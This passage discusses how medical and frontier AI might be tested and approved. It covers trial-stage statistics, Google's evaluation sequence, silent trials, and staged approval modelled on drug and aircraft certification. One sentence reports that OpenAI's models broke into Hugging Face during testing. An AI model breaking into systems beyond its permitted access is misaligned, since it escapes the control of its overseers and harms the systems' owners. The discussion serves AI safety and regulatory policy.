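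A company can often get a device cleared by showing that it resembles one already on sale. That resemblance may be enough for software that measures the size of an organ on a scan, but it is much less convincing for software that tells doctors whom to treat, because finding more disease doesn't necessarily help patients live longer.

Researchers have registered thousands of trials of medical AI. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, counted 8,532 and sorted them into five stages:

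1. Testing the system on old records
2. Running it on current patients without letting it influence their care
3. Letting it advise doctors in a trial
4. Building it into ordinary work
5. Letting it act partly on its own, for example by adjusting a drug dose

The first stage accounted for 38% of the trials and the second for 21%. Only 30.5% of all the trials were randomized, and the median number of participants was 193. Rokach also notes that developers may update a system during a trial, so the system being tested may not stay the same throughout.

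In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, propose a sequence of evaluations for general-purpose models, such as chatbots that answer health questions. Developers would first test the underlying model, then test the specific product, and then monitor the product in use. Before a broad release, they might run a silent trial, a pilot in a clinic or a staged rollout. Developers and clinical staff would together set each product's passing scores according to its risks.

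Silent trials give AI testing an advantage over drug testing, because researchers can compare a system's advice with real patients' outcomes without exposing the patients to its mistakes. But a silent trial can't show whether doctors would have followed the advice. For that, researchers need a trial in which some doctors see the advice and others don't. Google's proposal would be stronger if it required such a trial before the release of products that influence serious treatment decisions.

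### Proposals for approval in stages

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would work at present for the most capable AI models. They argue that such approval depends on a regulator who can identify the product, observe the tests and measure known risks. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and can count cases of it. Some of the worst harms people fear from AI have never happened, so nobody can estimate their frequency or be sure that a test covers the right ones. A thief could also copy and use an unreleased model, whereas an unapproved drug can sit safely on a shelf.

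Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop are more favourable to the FDA's approach in *Safe Before Sale*, a 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. Carpenter and Ezell cite them for the idea that regulators might need to approve the work of companies that build products on someone else's model, as well as the work of the original developer. This would address the problem of changing products, since a hospital's chatbot may behave differently from the model it is built on. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that such companies may lack the expertise and model access that rigorous testing requires.

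*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes several approval stages, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft. A company would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After the experiments, the regulator could approve the model for particular uses, with continuing safety duties.

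The case for starting this early is strong. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, so a regulator that examined them only just before release would have been too late. But adding approval stages doesn't make the tests better. *Certified Safe* itself lists among the main difficulties writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments to test them.

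A legal requirement could still lead to better tests. In 1962, when Congress began requiring proof that drugs worked, few people knew how to run the necessary trials, but companies then had a strong reason to learn. Carpenter and Ezell likewise think that regulators could start with lighter rules and tighten them as testing improves. They also see a danger in this, because the FDA gained many of its powers after disasters, and the worst harms from AI might be much harder to recover from.
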